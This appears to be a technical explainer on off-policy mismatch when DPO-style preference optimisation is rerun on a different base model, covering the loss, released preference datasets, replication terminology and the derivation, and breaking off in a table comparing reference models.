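# Off-policy mismatch when preference optimisation is rerun on a different base model

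## Preference pairs, the models that wrote them, and the models trained on them

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a large language model. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better, and train the model to favour the better kind. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that does this with a single classification loss. Pairs are expensive to collect, so research groups publish theirs and other groups reuse them. Language models, and sometimes people, wrote the responses in those pairs, and the model that a later group trains is usually a different one. Off-policy mismatch is the difference between the distribution that produced the pairs and the distribution of the model trained on them. It makes results hard to interpret when somebody reruns a published recipe on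 another model, with the same pairs and the same loss, and gets a different result, because the method may have failed to replicate or may no longer be the same method.

### Policies, judges and pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt $x$ and on the tokens written so far. Multiplying these along a response $y$ of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

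$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning has the word "policy" for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat a language model as a policy whose actions are tokens. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms. A 50-token response whose tokens each had probability 0.3 has a log-probability of about −60.

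Preference training usually starts from a checkpoint produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to imitate example responses. In the textbook procedure, developers sample two responses to a prompt from this checkpoint and ask a judge which is better. The judge can be a person, another language model, or a reward model (a network trained to score responses).

Human preference judgements are noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's closely trained labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports average agreement of only about 63% between its researchers and its crowdworkers.

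The Bradley–Terry model turns such noisy choices into something one can fit. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r$, and that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap counts: adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. The assumption is a strong one. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A does not fit it at all.

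### The DPO loss

The older recipe has two steps. Developers fit a reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it, with a penalty for drifting from where it began. DPO aims at the same objective in one step (a change of variables gets rid of the separate reward model). The loss depends on how far training has moved the log-probability of each response $y$:

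$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For one pair, with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

and DPO minimises the average of $\ell$ over all the pairs in the dataset.

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting checkpoint. $\Delta(y)$ is positive when response $y$ is more probable under $\pi_\theta$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to the reference.

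This example uses one preference pair with made-up numbers and $\beta = 0.1$, the value *From r to Q* (2024) used for its DPO runs on Reddit summaries.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −60 | −50 |
| Log-probability under the model in training | −56 | −58 |
| Change | +4 | −8 |
| Change times $\beta$ | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The gap between the two entries in the last row is 1.2. Since $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.77$, or about 0.26. Before training, the two models were identical, so both changes were zero, $\sigma(0)$ was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. The pair also has less effect on the parameters now, because Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is weighted by the probability the model still gives to the wrong order, which here has fallen from 0.5 to 0.23. With $\beta = 0.5$,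 the same changes would give a gap of 6 and a loss close to zero, and the pair would have almost no further effect on the parameters.

The data-generating model, which wrote the responses, does not appear in this formula. A researcher can therefore compute the loss for any text that the trained model and the reference can score, which makes it possible to reuse the pairs. The initial loss also hides the mismatch, because it is 0.69 both for a pair that the starting checkpoint might easily have written and for one that it would almost never write.

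Other methods also train directly on preference pairs, and the family can be called "DPO-style training". SimPO drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) penalises the model until the chosen response beats the rejected one by a fixed margin in log-probability, and adds an imitation term to keep the model near the SFT checkpoint. Neither loss includes a term for the model that generated the pairs.

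### On-policy and off-policy pairs

A preference pair is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy if another model or a person did. The SLiC-HF paper, from Google, was early to use the term "off-policy" in this setting. It describes training T5 models on comparisons that OpenAI had collected for its own models, and warns that such data "might differ much" from what the SFT model would write.

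"The model in question" is where the trouble starts, because papers attach "on-policy" to at least three arrangements:

1. The starting checkpoint writes all the pairs once, before training, and the run then uses that fixed set to the end.
2. The model writes new pairs continually as it trains, and a judge labels them along the way.
3. The starting checkpoint writes one response in each pair and some other model writes the other. The developers of Tulu 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, use the word this way for part of their data.

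The 2026 survey by Zhao and colleagues counts learning as on-policy only if the samples come from the current policy. By that definition, pairs sampled once from the starting checkpoint are on-policy only for the first update. The distinction matters because by the end of training the model may write quite differently from the checkpoint it started as. A run like those in *From r to Q*, with one pass over some 61,600 training comparisons in batches of 32, makes about 1,900 updates. Iterative DPO falls between sampling once and sampling afresh for every update. In each round, it samples from the current model, labels the samples and runs DPO on them.

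Preference data are offline if the dataset is fixed during training and online if it keeps growing. This distinction often coincides with the one between off-policy and on-policy data, but not always. For example, if a developer queries a stronger model for new pairs throughout a run, the data are online but off-policy.

The degree of mismatch also varies. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average amount by which responses sampled from one policy have a higher log-probability under that policy than under another. Stiennon and colleagues report it for many of the policies that wrote their summaries, each measured against a supervised baseline. Some were best-of-N policies, which sample N summaries from the baseline and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. Their divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. Policies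 trained with reinforcement learning reached 19. Text from all these policies is "off-policy" for the baseline, but the sizes of the mismatch are very different. At a divergence of 1.2, a typical summary is about three times as probable under the policy that wrote it as under the baseline, and at 19 it is nearly 180 million times as probable.

Distance also differs from coverage, the extent to which a dataset contains the kinds of response the trained model may produce. A dataset of responses from many models can be far from a given checkpoint on average and still include many responses like the checkpoint's own.

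### Who wrote the released pairs

Five released datasets come up repeatedly. OpenAI's Reddit TL;DR comparisons and Anthropic's HH-RLHF are the oldest. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) and *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describe the datasets of the same names. The fifth is the Tulu 3 preference mixture, which *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares with other collections.

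| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Judge | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | Reddit users and 20 OpenAI policies | Paid labellers | 64,832 comparisons |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers | About 160,000 comparisons |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Three small Llama models fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset | People working with AI | 166,800 comparisons |
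| UltraFeedback | 17 commercial and open models | GPT-4 | 63,967 prompts with four responses each |
| Tulu 3 mixture (8B version) | 22 outside models and Tulu 3's own SFT checkpoint | GPT-4o | About 273,000 pairs |

The TL;DR comparisons came from a mix of sources, so the original study can't be treated as simply on-policy and the rerun as off-policy. Stiennon and colleagues list the source of each comparison and say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample. By their counts, about 44% of comparisons set a Reddit user's own summary against a model's, and about 41% set two samples from one policy against each other. Only 1,051 of some 64,700 have both summaries from the final 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, and none have both from the final 6.7-billion-parameter one, the starting checkpoint of OpenAI's best policy. However, OpenAI used the comparisons to fit a reward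 model, then sampled new summaries from the policy during reinforcement learning. A DPO run on the same file doesn't sample new summaries. *From r to Q* applied DPO to these comparisons using Pythia 2.8B, which had written none of the summaries.

HH-RLHF is a record of a moving target. The Anthropic paper divides it into three parts:

- A base set of 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons comes from a model trained to behave as if it had a prompt full of helpful dialogues.
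- Another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons come from rejection sampling, in which the system usually drew 16 responses and a preference model picked among them.
- The last 22,000, all on helpfulness, come from a succession of models trained with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly over about five weeks.

More than one policy wrote this dataset, so it can't be fully on-policy for any starting checkpoint. People keep using it with models that have little in common with the models that wrote it. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) pairs it with Qwen3-8B-Base.

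Of the five datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF makes it easiest to approximate the models that generated the data. Ji and colleagues avoided chat models whose training data is not public. They fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models on the public Alpaca instructions and used them to generate the responses, so another group can train similar models. The match would still be imperfect, because for each prompt they sampled one response at default settings and ten at a higher temperature (which makes sampling more random), then kept those that were clear and different from one another.

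Two groups can also name the same safety dataset but train on different pairs, so a rerun on a different base model can change the data as well as the model. In PKU-SafeRLHF the chosen response is the safer of two, which may still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the labels, and it classed 82.2% of the chosen responses in 43,452 of these pairs as unsafe. In HH-RLHF it classed 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe. The paper then kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 16% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 8% of HH-RLHF. *Suan* (2026) instead builds its PKU-SafeRLHF pairs from the dataset's own safe and unsafe flags, and takes 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

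To build UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues drew four different models at random for each prompt, from a pool that ranges from Pythia-12B and Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. They also added a randomly chosen principle to each model's instructions to vary its behaviour, so the responses are not quite what the models would write given the prompt alone. Many DPO runs use a "binarised" version, which *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as taking the highest-scoring response as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. The two responses in a pair therefore always come from different models, so no pair is fully on-policy for any checkpoint. An average member of the pool wrote one side of about 12% of the pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also samples from a pool of models, but uses 30 newer ones with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters.

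The Tulu 3 mixture uses UltraFeedback's procedure and adds the developers' own checkpoint to the models that write responses. The developers label 19,444 pairs as on-policy, about 7% of the 8B mixture, and the checkpoint wrote one of the two responses in each. The rest of the mixture is already off-policy, and rerunning the recipe on a different base model makes that 7% off-policy too.

### What a rerun can change

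A rerun applies a published recipe and its released pairs to a different starting checkpoint. The difference can lie in several places:

- **The pretrained base.** Moving from Llama to Qwen changes what the model knows and how it tends to phrase things. It also changes the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, so log-probabilities per token are no longer directly comparable.
- **The SFT data.** Two checkpoints built on one base can write very differently if they imitated different examples.
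- **The reference model.** As a copy of the starting checkpoint it normally changes without anyone deciding that it should, though Rafailov and colleagues suggest a specially fine-tuned reference for people who lack the data-generating model.
- **The distance between the model and the pairs.** The same response may be ordinary for one checkpoint and very improbable for another.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the same SFT dataset, then ran DPO on both with the same five preference datasets and fixed training settings. This comparison is about as well controlled as a change of base model can be. However, the reference model still changed with the base, and presumably so did the distance between the preference pairs and what the model itself would generate. A difference in outcome between a Llama run and a Qwen run on the same pairs could therefore come from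 this mismatch or from any other difference between the two models, and the design alone cannot separate these causes.

### The length-controlled win rate

Many experiments on preference data report one number, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge, by default GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with a baseline answer also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The plain win rate is how often the judge prefers the model's answer. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and preference training tends to lengthen them, so a model can raise its win rate by padding its answers. To correct for this, the length-controlled version fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. It then recomputes the win rate with the difference in length set to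 zero.

Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length before the benchmark existed. They fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons, with the policies' identities and the log ratio of the two summaries' lengths as inputs, then set the log ratio to zero to estimate preferences at equal length. This correction reduced their models' advantage over the Reddit users' summaries by about 5 percentage points, but labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over its supervised counterpart.

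The correction removes only the effect of length. If the judge favours bullet points or a confident tone, that bias stays in the score. This is a particular concern with UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 picked the winners in the training data and a close relative of GPT-4 judges the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to produce what GPT-4 models rate highly. The adjusted score is also a regression estimate, and it is less reliable when nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, because the data then contain few comparisons at equal length. The benchmark covers only single-turn instructions, so it is a poor guide to safety or to performance in long conversations.

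Starting checkpoints score differently before any preference training, so when preference optimisation is rerun on a different base model, the two models' final win rates are a poor measure of how the pairs affected each one. The gain over each model's own SFT checkpoint is a better measure, though gains are also hard to compare when one model starts with a win rate near 10% and the other near 40%.

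## What counts as the same method when the base model changes

Suppose one group runs DPO on a set of preference pairs and gains seven points on AlpacaEval 2, while a second group runs DPO on the same pairs with another base model and gains one point. Whether the second result counts against the first depends on what the first group meant by "our method". They could have meant the loss alone, the loss together with a particular dataset, or a whole procedure in which the starting checkpoint writes responses, a judge labels them, and the checkpoint is then trained on them.

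Rerunning preference optimisation on released pairs keeps the loss and the dataset fixed, but it changes the procedure if the original developers sampled the responses from their own checkpoint, because the new checkpoint wrote none of them. To keep the procedure fixed, the second group would need a resampled run, in which the new checkpoint writes new responses to the same prompts, the same judge labels them, and training goes ahead as before. This replaces every response in the dataset.

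| What "the method" names | What has to stay fixed | What a good result shows | What a bad result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss | The formula | The formula works for one more combination of model and pairs | Whether the model, the pairs or the settings were at fault |
| The loss with its dataset | The formula, prompts, responses and labels | These pairs help another checkpoint too | Whether the pairs suit the new checkpoint badly or the original gain was a fluke |
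| The whole procedure | The sampling rule, the judge and the formula | The procedure works from a different starting point | Whether the new checkpoint wrote unhelpful pairs or the procedure is weaker than it looked |

Papers about new losses often mix these readings. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tested one loss on data obtained in two ways. In their Base setup, which follows the pipeline of the earlier open model Zephyr, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B themselves, then trained both on the released UltraFeedback pairs. In their Instruct setup, they took the companies' own instruction-tuned versions of the two models, had each write five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small ranking model, PairRM, to pick the best and worst. Moving from Mistral to Llama is therefore a rerun in the Base setup and a resampled run in the Instruct setup. In earlier work on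 the SLiC-HF loss, Zhao and colleagues called training on another model's pairs "direct" and training on the model's own pairs "sample-rank".

SimPO's length-controlled win rate was higher than DPO's in all three setups, by 6.4 points on Mistral-Base, 5.3 on Mistral-Instruct and 4.4 on Llama-3-Instruct. DPO's gain over the starting checkpoint varied much more, at 6.7, 9.7 and 14.3 points respectively. These results don't show how much of that variation comes from the source of the responses in the pairs, because the checkpoint and the judge changed as well. Meng and colleagues report much better results when a stronger reward model ranks the samples. They used that reward model for their best-known model, built on Gemma 2, so strictly the Gemma run doesn't repeat the Llama-3-Instruct procedure either.

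### The DPO paper's two steps

Rafailov and colleagues outline DPO as a pipeline with two steps:

1. For every prompt, sample two responses from the reference model and have people label the better one.
2. Train the model to minimise the DPO loss, given that reference model, those pairs and a chosen $\beta$.

In this outline, the reference model writes the pairs as well as serving as the baseline in the loss.

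Directly after outlining the method, "Direct Preference Optimization" acknowledges that people would rather reuse public preference pairs than collect new ones. It recommends using the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference if that model is available, and otherwise fine-tuning another model on the chosen responses to serve as the reference. The paper says this fine-tuning helps reduce the shift between the true reference distribution, which is unavailable, and its substitute.

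The workaround is a partial repair even on paper. Suppose a single model $\mu$ wrote both responses in every pair. The chosen responses then follow the distribution

$$\mu_w(y \mid x) = 2\,\mu(y \mid x)\,P(y \text{ beats a fresh sample from } \mu)$$

A response that wins 80% of its comparisons is 1.6 times as common among the chosen responses as in the model's ordinary output, and one that wins 10% is a fifth as common. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses therefore trains the stand-in towards better responses than $\mu$ typically produces, and the rejected responses tend to be less probable under the stand-in than under $\mu$. Noisy judges shrink this effect because they pull win rates towards a half. The workaround also changes the checkpoint before DPO begins, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know how the pairs affect a particular checkpoint.

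Only one of the paper's three experiments needed it. In the film-review experiment, the researchers carried out both steps of the outline. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews and had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings. A sentiment classifier, used in place of human labellers, ranked the four continuations, which gave six pairs per opening.

For Reddit summaries, "Direct Preference Optimization" started from a public GPT-J model that another group had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The paper describes the preference data as samples from "a different, but similarly-trained, SFT model", which understates the difference, because the comparisons came from many sources. The experiment followed neither half of the advice, since the reference model had not generated the data or been fine-tuned on the chosen responses. DPO still worked, with GPT-4 preferring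 its summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from the same GPT-J model.

Only the dialogue experiment used the workaround. No suitable SFT model existed for Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs, so the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses and ran DPO on the resulting model. Of the computationally efficient methods they tried, only DPO improved on the dataset's chosen responses, again with GPT-4 as judge.

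The DPO paper is good evidence that training on other models' preference pairs can work. It does not compare those pairs with the checkpoint's own on the same task, so it does not estimate how much the substitution hurts performance.

The AI company Thinking Machines still tells users of its training service, in its guide *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, that the base model should be "in-distribution with the preference data" and that they should start with light SFT or collect on-policy preferences. Rafailov and colleagues' instructions for the DPO reference code differ slightly, recommending preference data that ideally come from the same distribution as the SFT examples. A group could follow that recommendation by fine-tuning on text that resembles the preference pairs and still have a model that would rarely write the responses in them.

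### The argument that the dataset is only an input

One can argue that a rerun on a new base tests the same method:

1. A training method is a rule that turns inputs into a trained model.
2. DPO's inputs are a reference model, a set of labelled pairs and a value of $\beta$. The identity of the data-generating model is not among them.
3. Applying a rule to different inputs does not make it a different rule.
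4. So DPO on a new base, with the old pairs, is the same method.

This matches how people use the word "method". People don't call linear regression a new method when they apply it to a second dataset, and they count the DPO paper's Reddit and dialogue experiments as DPO.

An obvious objection is that this argument counts too many things as the same method. It would include computing the loss on pairs in a language the model has never seen, or on responses matched to the wrong prompts. A defender can accept this, and probably should. But then "same method" gives no reason to expect a similar result, which is what made the label useful, and a failed rerun is evidence against the original only if the original claim covered inputs like the new ones.

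The inputs also depend on each other, because in the two-step outline the choice of reference model determines the distribution of the preference pairs. A rerun replaces the reference model but keeps the same pairs, which breaks this link even though each is a valid input to the loss on its own.

The same puzzle arises with $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for Reddit summaries. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the best value depends on both the model and the data, and Meng and colleagues found tuning crucial for every offline method they tried. Someone rerunning the method can copy the published value or repeat the search that produced it. On a new base model, these will often give different values, and either choice can be defended as doing what the original developers did.

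### The argument that sampling is part of the method

The opposing case starts from the outline instead of the formula:

1. DPO is a procedure with two steps, and in the first the reference model writes both responses.
2. A procedure with one step replaced is a different procedure.
3. In a rerun from released pairs, the new reference model writes nothing.
4. So the rerun tests a different method.

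This argument is persuasive because the instruction "sample from your own checkpoint" produces a different dataset for each model. Reusing the first model's dataset to train a second model copies the result of the procedure without following it. The data might still help if the two models produce similar outputs.

The weakest premise is that the two-step procedure defines DPO. Rafailov and colleagues relaxed the sampling step immediately after describing it, and on a strict reading two of their three experiments were not DPO. Their workaround in the dialogue experiment gives the premise some support, because it suggests they saw the departure as a problem to fix. But they made no such fix in the Reddit experiment, so this defence fits that experiment poorly.

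Some changes to a procedure, such as using a different brand of graphics card, don't matter, and leaving out the sampling step may be one of them. Lambert writes that around the release of Tulu 3 in late 2024, developers generally believed that some responses had to come from the model being trained, but that this view later changed. In 2025 the developers of two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, followed a theory called delta learning, which holds that the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. Both groups took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. If delta learning holds for a given checkpoint and dataset, the sampling step is unnecessary there. Whether it holds is an empirical question that defining "method" more carefully can't settle.

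The sampling argument applies only where the original developers used their own checkpoint to generate some of the pairs. The recipe for the Qwen pairs doesn't involve the model being trained, so a group that trains a new base model on the released pairs has followed the recipe exactly.

With that restriction, both arguments can be sound, because one concerns the loss and the other the procedure. The remaining dispute is whether a published result supports the loss or the procedure. Lambert judges the choice among DPO-style algorithms to be "far less important than the initial model and the data used". If so, a group that reuses only the loss is keeping the part that contributes least to the score.

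### Four hard cases

Suppose two groups fine-tune similar base models on similar examples, producing sibling SFT checkpoints, and the second group reuses the first group's preference pairs. On the input argument, nothing has changed. On the sampling argument, the method has changed, though perhaps only slightly, which exposes a flaw in that argument: it classes methods as the same or different when the distance between them is a matter of degree. Rafailov and colleagues treated their Reddit experiment as a sibling case and made no correction. The rerun can reasonably be said to approximate the original procedure to the extent that the second checkpoint would have written similar responses. A researcher can check this by comparing the log-probabilities that checkpoint gives to the released pairs with those it gives to its own samples.

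A larger model in the same family usually shares the smaller one's tokeniser and much of its training data, but it is also more capable. If the smaller model wrote the preference pairs, even the chosen responses may be worse than what the larger model writes unaided. The labels can still push training in a useful direction, since the better of two weak responses is still better. But if the rerun disappoints, either the mismatch in style or the gap in quality could be the cause, and the pairs alone can't show which. A run on pairs resampled from the larger model can't show which either, because it removes both at once.

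**An instruct model that has already had preference training.** Here a resampled run satisfies the sampling argument completely, and something has still changed. The policy that DPO aims for is the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose earlier training, starting from an SFT model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and using the same reward and $\beta$, had already brought the reference to this optimum. Then $\pi_{\text{ref}} \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, and the target of a second round is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$, the same as for a single run from the SFT model with half the $\beta$. The doubling is an idealisation, because real rewards differ between rounds and real training stops short of the optimum, but it shows that the same $\beta$ can permit a larger total departure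 from the SFT model. Researchers often can't tell whether their reference model has already had preference training. Meng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the instruct checkpoints they used had been through SFT only or a full course of preference training, and they call them SFT models for simplicity.

The *SimPO* Base setup trained Mistral and Llama on preference pairs written by other models. Under both arguments, a rerun on a third base counts as the same method, because the loss and dataset are the same and the original had no sampling from the starting checkpoint to leave out. The mismatch may still be larger or smaller for the third base than for the first two. The DPO paper's dialogue experiment also used other models' pairs, but its recipe includes fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so a group that runs DPO on HH-RLHF straight from its own chat model has left out a step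 under either argument.

### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

Scientists have a vocabulary for repeated studies, though they have not always agreed on it. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer science, adopted definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" that were close to the reverse of those in many other fields. It later changed them, as *Stability is Stable* (2023) recounts, to agree better with the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The National Academies define three terms:

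- Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis.
- Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that ask the same scientific question, where each study has obtained its own data.
- Generalisability is the extent to which results apply in contexts or populations that differ from the original one.

Machine-learning researchers also use a four-way grid. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, sorts studies by whether the data and the analysis are the same or different. It calls work "robust" when the conclusion holds under a different analysis of the same data. Neither scheme was designed for preference pairs, so the placements below involve some judgement.

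| What the second group does | National Academies | NeurIPS grid |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, same pairs, same code | Reproducibility | Reproducible |
| Same checkpoint writes new pairs | Replicability | Replicable |
| New base, released pairs | Generalisability | Robust, if the base counts as part of the analysis |
| New base writes its own pairs | Generalisability | Generalisable |

Rerunning preference optimisation on a new base model with the old pairs is not a reproduction under either scheme, because a reproduction would have to start from the same checkpoint. Calling it a replication is also a stretch, since the model is new but the pairs are not. The National Academies' term "generalisability" fits best, if base models are treated as the population. The same term also covers a run with pairs resampled from the new model, so anyone reporting that a method "failed to generalise"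 also has to state whether the pairs came from the new model or an old one.

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, count a study as a replication if agreement with the earlier claim should raise confidence in it and disagreement should lower it. The study doesn't have to repeat the original procedure. If disagreement would only mark a limit on where the claim holds, the study is a generalisability test. The same rerun can be either, depending on the claim. If the original preference pairs fail to improve a new 7-billion-parameter model, that should reduce confidence in the claim "these pairs improve 7-billion-parameter chat models". It should hardly affect the claim "training a model on its own labelled samples improves it", because the samples came from a different model.

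On Machery's account in *What Is a Replication?* (2022), a replication draws new samples of those components that the original experiment treated as random samples from a wider set. Whether a rerun on a different base model fits this account depends on whether the original developers treated their base model as a sample from a population of models or as a fixed part of the design. Researchers seldom state which, and they pick base models for availability and size, not at random. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that Machery's account is too restrictive about what one may generalise from a replication and misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalisability. If they are right, the lack of random selection doesn't by itself rule out learning about other base models from a rerun.

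What people regard as a replication can also change as they learn more. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who showed with frog hearts that nerves release a chemical signal. Later attempts failed, and they looked like replications until it emerged that Loewi had used winter frogs and the others summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently. Off-policy mismatch could be a difference of that kind, or it could be a convenient excuse. Nosek and Errington warn that people who classify a study after seeing its outcome can dismiss unwelcome failures as non-replications while counting successes as confirmation. A group planning a rerun can guard against this with little extra computation. DPO already requires the reference model's log-probability for every response, and Lambert notes that these can be computed before training starts. The group can use them to measure how unusual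 the released pairs are for its checkpoint, and commit to what a failure would mean before it sees a win rate.

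## What the mathematics says about who wrote the pairs

The DPO loss has no term for the model that generated the data, so under ideal conditions it doesn't matter which model wrote the pairs. Released preference data fall short of those conditions in several ways, and each can affect a rerun differently.

### From the reward objective to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used. For a prompt $x$, it asks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

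$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Define $\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The policy has no effect on $Z(x)$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy.
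2. Take logarithms and rearrange to express the reward in terms of that policy. The reward of $y$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ plus $\beta$ times the difference $\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.
3. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. The probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ becomes $\sigma(\beta[\Delta(y_1) - \Delta(y_2)])$, where $\Delta$ is the change in log-probability from the reference.
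4. Choose the parameters that make the judge's recorded choices most probable. Minus the logarithm of that probability is the DPO loss.

The cancellation makes the method practical, since nobody can sum over every possible response. It also means comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that the pairwise likelihood has no unique best reward function unless the reward of some response is already known. This is harmless while comparisons link all the responses, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it matters a good deal when some responses have no comparisons.

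None of the four steps depends on where $y_1$ and $y_2$ came from. The data-generating model, $\mu$, enters only through the make-up of the dataset. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, make this exact. With unlimited labels, minimising the DPO loss is the same as minimising

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y')\big)$$

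Here $n(y,y')$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$, $p^*$ is the judge's probability of preferring $y$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the trained model implies. The choice of $\mu$ affects only the counts $n$.

### When the counts stop mattering

Each divergence in that sum is zero when the model's implied probability equals the judge's. If one policy achieves this for every pair at once, it minimises the sum whatever the counts are, and $\mu$ drops out. For that to happen:

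- The dataset needs unlimited labels, so that the recorded frequencies equal the judge's true probabilities.
- The pairs need full coverage. Not every possible pair has to appear, because comparing A with B and B with C also fixes the gap between A and C, but a chain of comparisons has to reach every response.
- The model needs to be flexible enough that some setting of its parameters gives the optimal policy.

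The Bradley–Terry model also has to describe the judge's preferences. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 75% of the time. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses equal rewards. If nearly all the data compare A with B, the best fit gives A a much higher reward than B. For such a judge, how often each pair is compared affects the fit even for a perfectly flexible model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies more generally how the solution depends on sampling, for DPO and for IPO, a related loss.

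If all the conditions held, DPO would have the same minimiser whether the pairs came from the starting checkpoint, GPT-4 or a random text generator. But that minimiser would still depend on the reference model, which a rerun replaces. Two base models could therefore end up with different policies even on ideal data, and off-policy mismatch would not be the cause.

### One pair and two references

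Suppose the judge prefers response A to response B 75% of the time. The original reference gives A and B equal probability. The new one gives A a probability of 0.01 and B 0.04. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the odds that result from an exact fit:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{0.75}{0.25}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

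| Odds of A to B | Original reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|
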